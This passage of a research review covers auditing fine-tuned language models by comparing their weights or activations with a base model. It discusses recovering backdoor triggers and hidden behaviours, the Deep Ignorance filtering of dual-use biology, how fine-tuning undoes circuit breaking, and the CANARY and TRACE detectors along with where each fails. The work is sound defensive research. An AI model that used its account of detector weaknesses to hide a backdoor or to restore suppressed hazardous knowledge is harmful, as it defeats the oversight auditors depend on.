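The refined version placed a word naming the hidden behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, half of which were altered to make detection harder. On the unaltered backdoors, the token counts from *Diff Mining* did as well as any other method. Every method failed on some backdoor or some altered version, so a negative result from any one of them does not show that a model has no backdoor.

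Computing these scores requires knowing the right word in advance. A real auditor would have to notice that "whale" mattered among many lists of tokens from dozens of layers. Each hidden behaviour also appeared in hundreds of training examples, far more than one fact among many usually would. Still, the experiment shows that a few directions in a weight difference can be readable when the difference comes from full fine-tuning.

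Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked at the matrices that read from the residual stream. A training step changes such a matrix by a sum of outer products g hᵀ, where h is the vector the matrix received at some token and g is the error signal at that token. The input directions of the change should therefore point towards words in the training text. When they ranked every token in the vocabulary by how well it matched these directions, the trigger came first or second in models whose hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data.

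They then trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in the controls. The method had found a word the model was trained on, whether or not that word changed the model's behavior. This is a problem for detecting backdoors, but an auditor looking for implanted facts might use the method to recover the names of the subjects a model was trained on. Nobody has tested this on models with newly taught facts.

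### Training an adapter to state what changed

Goel and colleagues leave the interpretation to training. In diff interpretation tuning, they make thousands of fine-tuned versions of one base model, each with a known description, and train a single extra adapter A that makes every version state its own description. If Mᵢ is a fine-tuned model, q a question and yᵢ the right answer, the adapter minimizes

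(1/n) Σ loss(Mᵢ with A added, question q, answer yᵢ)

The same adapter has to work for all n models, so it can't succeed by memorizing one answer. If it learns a general way to turn weight changes into descriptions, it should also work on a model it wasn't trained on.

In the test closest to factual knowledge, each fine-tuned model learned about one invented news event. One headline reported that a championship dragon boat race had thrilled crowds at a multicultural summer celebration in Vancouver. For each event, a language model wrote 100 stories that spread the headline's content throughout the text without restating it in one sentence. Goel and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter on each set of stories, then used 8,760 of the resulting models to train the interpreting adapter and kept 100 for testing.

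They then asked each test model, with the interpreting adapter added, what headline it had been trained on. A language model scored the answers against the true headlines on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.22 for Qwen3-4B and 4.56 for Gemma3-4B. The answers are complete statements about an event, so the method recovers more than a topic or a list of words.

However, anyone who knew the training prompt could have learned about the event from the model's own writing. Goel and colleagues also gave the models that exact prompt, "Please generate a short news story", and had another model summarize the result as a headline. These summaries did worse than the interpreting adapter, but they attribute the difference to details in the stories that were not in the headline.

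A separate adapter learned to name a model's hidden topic, a subject such as basketball that the model mentioned only when the prompt began with a secret code. The table gives each adapter's average scores on both tasks for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Direct question, no adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

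Outside its own task, each adapter did hardly better than asking the model directly. Neither had learned to interpret weight changes in general. Goel and colleagues think larger and more varied training sets might help, but an auditor using the method today would first have to guess what kind of change to expect, then make thousands of models with that kind of change to train an adapter on.

The adapters also could not recover everything in a weight difference. When Goel and colleagues trained one to report the secret code instead of the topic, it was right in 0 of 100 cases for each of five models. They suggest that naming the trigger requires working backwards through the mechanism that recognizes it, whereas a model can reveal a behaviour by starting to produce it. The same difficulty might apply to a fact the model can recall in only one direction.

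A topic adapter trained only on rank-1 changes also worked on higher-rank changes and on full fine-tuning, so success did not depend on the changes being low-rank. It worked less well on fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. These results don't show where the information was stored, because the interpreting adapter runs inside the changed model, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether it responds to the weights themselves or to the activations they produce.

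### Readable without being sparse

Contrastive decoding and the news adapter, the methods that recovered actual claims, do not identify which weights store them. These methods could work even if a fact were spread very thinly through the network. Suppose that 1,000 components each raise a token's logit by 0.005. An auditor who inspected any one of them would probably see nothing unusual. Together they raise the logit by 5, which multiplies the token's odds by about 148, and a comparison of outputs would show this immediately. Stored content can also be easy to find but not readable, as with the memory slots that Lin and colleagues updated.

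An auditor who only wants to know what a model learned may not need the weight change to be sparse. But readable output helps much less with removing the fact or proving that no others are present. For example, contrastive decoding may produce 50 texts about Relyvrio and none about a second subject that the model learned less thoroughly.

Researchers have recovered the most detail from the most narrowly trained models, those trained on a single false story or news event. From more broadly trained models, such as the diluted baking models and the commercial chat models, they recovered only words or subjects. This difference may partly reflect which methods they tried. The diluted baking models already exist, so running contrastive decoding on them would be an obvious way to check.

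Dependence on the base model varies more. In contrastive decoding, setting β to 0 removes the base model. For the small Gemma model, this lowered the average grade only from 4.31 to 3.71, so much of the planted content came out simply because the model was writing freely without a chat template. For Qwen3 32B, the grade fell from 3.49 to 1.82, although removing the filter on improbable tokens raised it to 3.13. The amplification method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* can also replace the base model with a reference that has been given a safety prompt.

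Weight comparisons have fewer alternatives when the correct base model is unavailable. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights themselves instead of the difference, detection was perfect for some models and close to guessing for others. Subtracting the weights of an unrelated model, like the one in the mismatched OLMo release that Altaf found, would be worse than subtracting nothing, because the result would contain every difference between two separate training runs. An interpreting adapter avoids the subtraction but works only on models descended from the base model it was trained for.

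## Teaching dangerous biology to a model that never learned it

The facts in the recovery experiments were mostly harmless inventions, and the base models already had a good deal of knowledge about subjects such as baking and medicine. A more worrying case is when developers keep a dangerous subject out of a model's training data and someone else later fine-tunes the model on it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models and tried to teach them what was missing. These models resisted the fine-tuning far longer than models whose knowledge had only been suppressed after training. The researchers measured test scores but did not look for the new facts in the weights.

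### Keeping a subject out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of mostly web text. The unfiltered and filtered models differed only in their training data. The filter used a list of 6,178 terms that a language model had extracted from about 15,000 scientific papers on dual-use biology, which is research with both beneficial and harmful applications. The strong version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which amounted to 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The weak version did the same in the main stage, but in a shorter final stage it passed flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering increased the total computation by less than 1%.

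O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions cover proxy knowledge, which is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Many can be answered without that knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, and three other models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when given only the options. The researchers removed those 405. They also used a harder format, in which they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the other options.

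| Model | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they could not compare the options. Extra practice on other multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered and weakly filtered models by about 2 points each, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. The unfiltered model was not an expert either. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored higher on the same multiple-choice questions, at 64.6%. Fine-tuning therefore had a gap of only 8 to 12 points to close.

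Filtering also did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered model. An auditor could correctly conclude that a model's weights contain no dangerous facts and still underestimate what the model can do with a search tool.

### Teaching the missing subject

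The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 dual-use papers from the same collection as the test questions. Each run lasted 10,000 steps and covered about 300 million tokens. Two runs updated every weight and two used LoRA. For comparison, the researchers gave the same training to unfiltered models they had protected with circuit breaking. This method trains adapters to scramble a model's activations only when it processes text on a forbidden subject.

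The filtered models improved, but after 10,000 steps they still scored below the unfiltered model's original score. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* reports that the circuit-broken model returned to that score after only a little fine-tuning. EleutherAI, the research organization that led the work, describes the filtered models as resistant rather than robust, because it expects enough good training data to overcome the filtering eventually. The fine-tuning needed little computing, about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

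Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Such articles are very unlikely to have taught the content of specialist papers, so the circuit-broken model must have kept most of that knowledge in its weights.

Later studies suggest that filtered models are less tamper-resistant than they first seemed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the released models and found that the filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one can vanish or reverse. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that its two smallest filtered models had recovered by the first checkpoint of fine-tuning.

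In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to 1 billion parameters. The largest model needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model of the same size that was also trained throughout pretraining to predict medical text badly needed about 2.1 million. Both figures are far below 300 million tokens, but a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning only their vocabulary and style, while answering a specialist question usually requires knowing the particular fact.

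Test scores are also imperfect evidence that a model has learned facts. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the dual-use papers to teach false biology, hoping that training on them would make the real subject harder to learn. Instead, the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the models had become familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions. Some of the improvement from the real papers may have the same cause.

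### New facts or restored access

A model that starts to give dangerous answers after fine-tuning may have learned new facts or regained access to old ones. If the base model never learned the subject, the facts must come from the fine-tuning data, and the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights must contain them in some form. If the base model learned the subject before its developers suppressed it, the facts may still be in the base weights, in which case they would largely cancel out when an auditor subtracts those weights from the fine-tuned ones.

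Suppose that W₀ is a model's original weight matrix, which includes the dangerous knowledge, and that its developers suppress the knowledge by adding a change S. The base model that the auditor receives is W₀ + S. If fine-tuning removes the suppression exactly, the weight difference is

ΔW = W₀ − (W₀ + S) = −S

In the circuit-breaking experiment, S consisted of low-rank adapters at six of the model's 32 layers. Removing them would leave a compact, low-rank difference like the one an auditor hopes to find, but it would contain none of the restored facts. A good method might still identify the subject of those facts, since Zhong and Raghunathan found traces of the removed subjects in the weight differences of models trained to forget. Real fine-tuning might not reverse S exactly. No study has compared the weight difference left by restored access with the one left by new facts, so the contrast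 between them is an inference.

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, supports part of it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that supposedly erased knowledge remained in the weights and came back after fine-tuning, even on other data. The network tended to return to its original way of encoding that knowledge. The study did not show that this applies to the larger models people use in practice. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise shows that fine-tuning on harmless text can bring back forgotten content. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes more generally that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a base model has it.

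It is less clear that adding absent knowledge must change the weights broadly. The slow learning in Gekhman's experiment and the 300 million tokens used here suggest that adding it takes a lot of data, but training on a lot of data need not change the weights greatly or in many places. Even a rank-1 adapter can hold thousands of short answers. Training on papers about many different topics would probably change the weights in more directions than training on a single false story. O'Brien and colleagues could have measured this in their models, but they reported test scores and did not analyse the weight differences.

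### Nobody has tried to read the facts

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have taught a model hazardous facts and then tried to recover them by comparing the model with its base model. O'Brien and colleagues released suitable models, in both filtered and unfiltered versions, and EleutherAI mentions model diffing as a use for them. The recovery methods might do worse on a model taught hazardous facts than on models trained on one false story, because contrastive decoding benefits from repetition and a particular fact might appear in only one or two of 24,453 papers.

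The closest experiment traces a model's test performance back to its training data. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly from dual-use papers, and calculated how much each token contributed to the model's performance on the biology questions. To check the result, they removed the most influential 10% of tokens and trained the model again. Its error on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

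The experiment shows that researchers can trace newly taught knowledge to particular passages. But the method needs the training data and intermediate states from the training run, and an auditor rarely has either. An auditor who had the data could just read it. The experiment also doesn't show where the model stored the knowledge or whether anyone could recover it from the weights.

### Detecting harmful fine-tuning

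Two recent methods try only to detect that someone has fine-tuned a model on harmful material. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, runs the base and fine-tuned models on 10 to 30 prompts from the relevant field and subtracts their activations at a middle layer. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to break activations into separate features, then divides up the difference. The method discards features related to formatting and style and measures the size of what remains:

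S(x) = ‖Δĥ(x)‖²

Here Δĥ(x) is the remaining activation difference for prompt x. An average score far above that of harmlessly fine-tuned models counts as a warning.

Parekh fine-tuned a small Qwen model on medical examples, with harmful advice making up between 1% and 20% of the data. Each result is the probability that a random harmful model scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. CANARY scored 1.000 even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. Searching the models' written answers revealed nothing until 7.5% of the examples were harmful. Two controls, which replaced the harmful advice with a harmless legal persona or random tokens, scored about 0.5.

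The method did less well in other settings. It scored only about 0.82 on one of the other three models with 5% harmful examples, and 0.82–0.86 on the Qwen model when Parekh trained it with a rank-4 adapter. In a further test, suppressing 16 features in the Qwen model cut its rate of harmful answers from 70% to 10%. So a harmful habit can be localized to a few directions in the activations, though this doesn't show that a set of biology facts could be.

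*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, which found that singular value decomposition worked poorly on its adapters, introduces a method of its own called TRACE. It uses only weights. For each base model, the researchers first fine-tune reference models in three groups. One group learns to comply with harmful requests, another learns to refuse them, and the last learns harmless chat, mathematics and coding. TRACE then approximates an unknown model's weight difference as a combination of two averages:

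ΔW ≈ a·μ_harm + b·μ_safe

The first average, μ_harm, comes from the models that comply, and the second, μ_safe, from the other two groups. Neither a nor b can be negative, and the model's score is a / (a + b). If the best fit is a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, the score is 0.25. The score measures the model's position between the two averages, not the share of its training data that was harmful.

The strictest control used pairs of models trained on identical prompts, one to answer the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. The researchers also ran CANARY on their models. The table gives average results for four base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

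| Test | TRACE | CANARY |
|---|---|---|
| Same data sources as the reference models | 0.911 | 0.676 |
| Same harmful prompts, answered or refused | 0.988 | 0.661 |
| Harmful data from a different public source | 1.000 | 0.734 |
| New data assembled for the test | 0.9998 | 0.727 |

TRACE did worst on the most familiar data, so the tests probably differed in difficulty. CANARY's low scores may partly reflect the use of low-rank adapters, a weakness Parekh had already found. Most of the models in these tests learned from only 100 examples. TRACE scored 0.995 at distinguishing models from harmless ones when five of the 100 examples were harmful, but only 0.718 when one was. In a larger trial on two models, with 10,000 varied examples, TRACE still ranked them accurately by their share of harmful data.

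The signal that TRACE detects is spread across the model's layers, since using an evenly spaced quarter of them worked almost as well as using all of them. The method also depends on reference models for the right kind of change. On models with hidden backdoors it scored 0.232, much worse than guessing, and adding 24 backdoored reference models for each base model raised the score only to 0.721.

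Both methods detect harmful behavior rather than hazardous knowledge. The models in Parekh's experiment learned to give bad medical advice, not accurate but dangerous science. TRACE's paired control compares a model that complies with harmful requests to one that has seen the same requests but refuses them, which largely removes the subject matter from the comparison. Someone could teach a model dangerous biology from published papers without training it to give bad advice or comply with harmful requests. Either method might miss such a model, and neither study tested one.

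### False alarms from legitimate biology

An auditor who cannot tell which facts a model learned might instead judge it by the subject of its fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows that the subject is often detectable when the training was narrow, although mixing in ordinary text can hide it. But vaccine developers, hospitals and university laboratories have good reasons to fine-tune models on virology, and their models may show the same signs as a dangerous one.

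The word list that O'Brien and colleagues used illustrates the overlap, since it includes terms such as "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics" that are common in harmless research. In a test on labelled documents, it caught 98% of the dual-use papers, but only 58% of the documents it flagged were dual-use. That share fell to 44% when the test included ordinary web pages. The researchers could at least search whole documents, whereas an auditor who decodes a model's activations may get only a few dozen words.

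No study appears to have measured how often legitimate biology models would set off these detectors. TRACE's harmless models learned chat, mathematics and coding, or learned to refuse. CANARY's test is somewhat more relevant because it compared harmful and harmless training within medicine. But distinguishing good medical advice from bad is different from distinguishing vaccine research from weapons research, where the same paper may serve both purposes.

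Even a low rate of false alarms would be a serious problem if dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 fine-tuned models are hazardous, and that a test detects 95% of hazardous models but also flags 5% of the others. These numbers are only illustrative. The test would produce

0.95 × 10 = 9.5 true alarms

0.05 × 9,990 = 499.5 false alarms

Investigators would have about 509 models to examine, fewer than 2% of them hazardous. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be genuine.

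The published tests are too small to establish a rate that low. TRACE's test on new data included 140 harmless models. Even if it had flagged none of them, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 2%, which would mean about 200 false alarms in this example. Parekh's proposed threshold allows a rate of up to 2.5%, or about 250 false alarms.

Running a second test on the flagged models would help if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. If the second test were as accurate as the first, about 9 hazardous models and 25 harmless ones would remain flagged. But if most of the false alarms came from legitimate biology models, a second test that responded to biology in general would flag many of them again. Investigators would then need evidence of the particular facts each model had learned, which neither CANARY nor TRACE provides.
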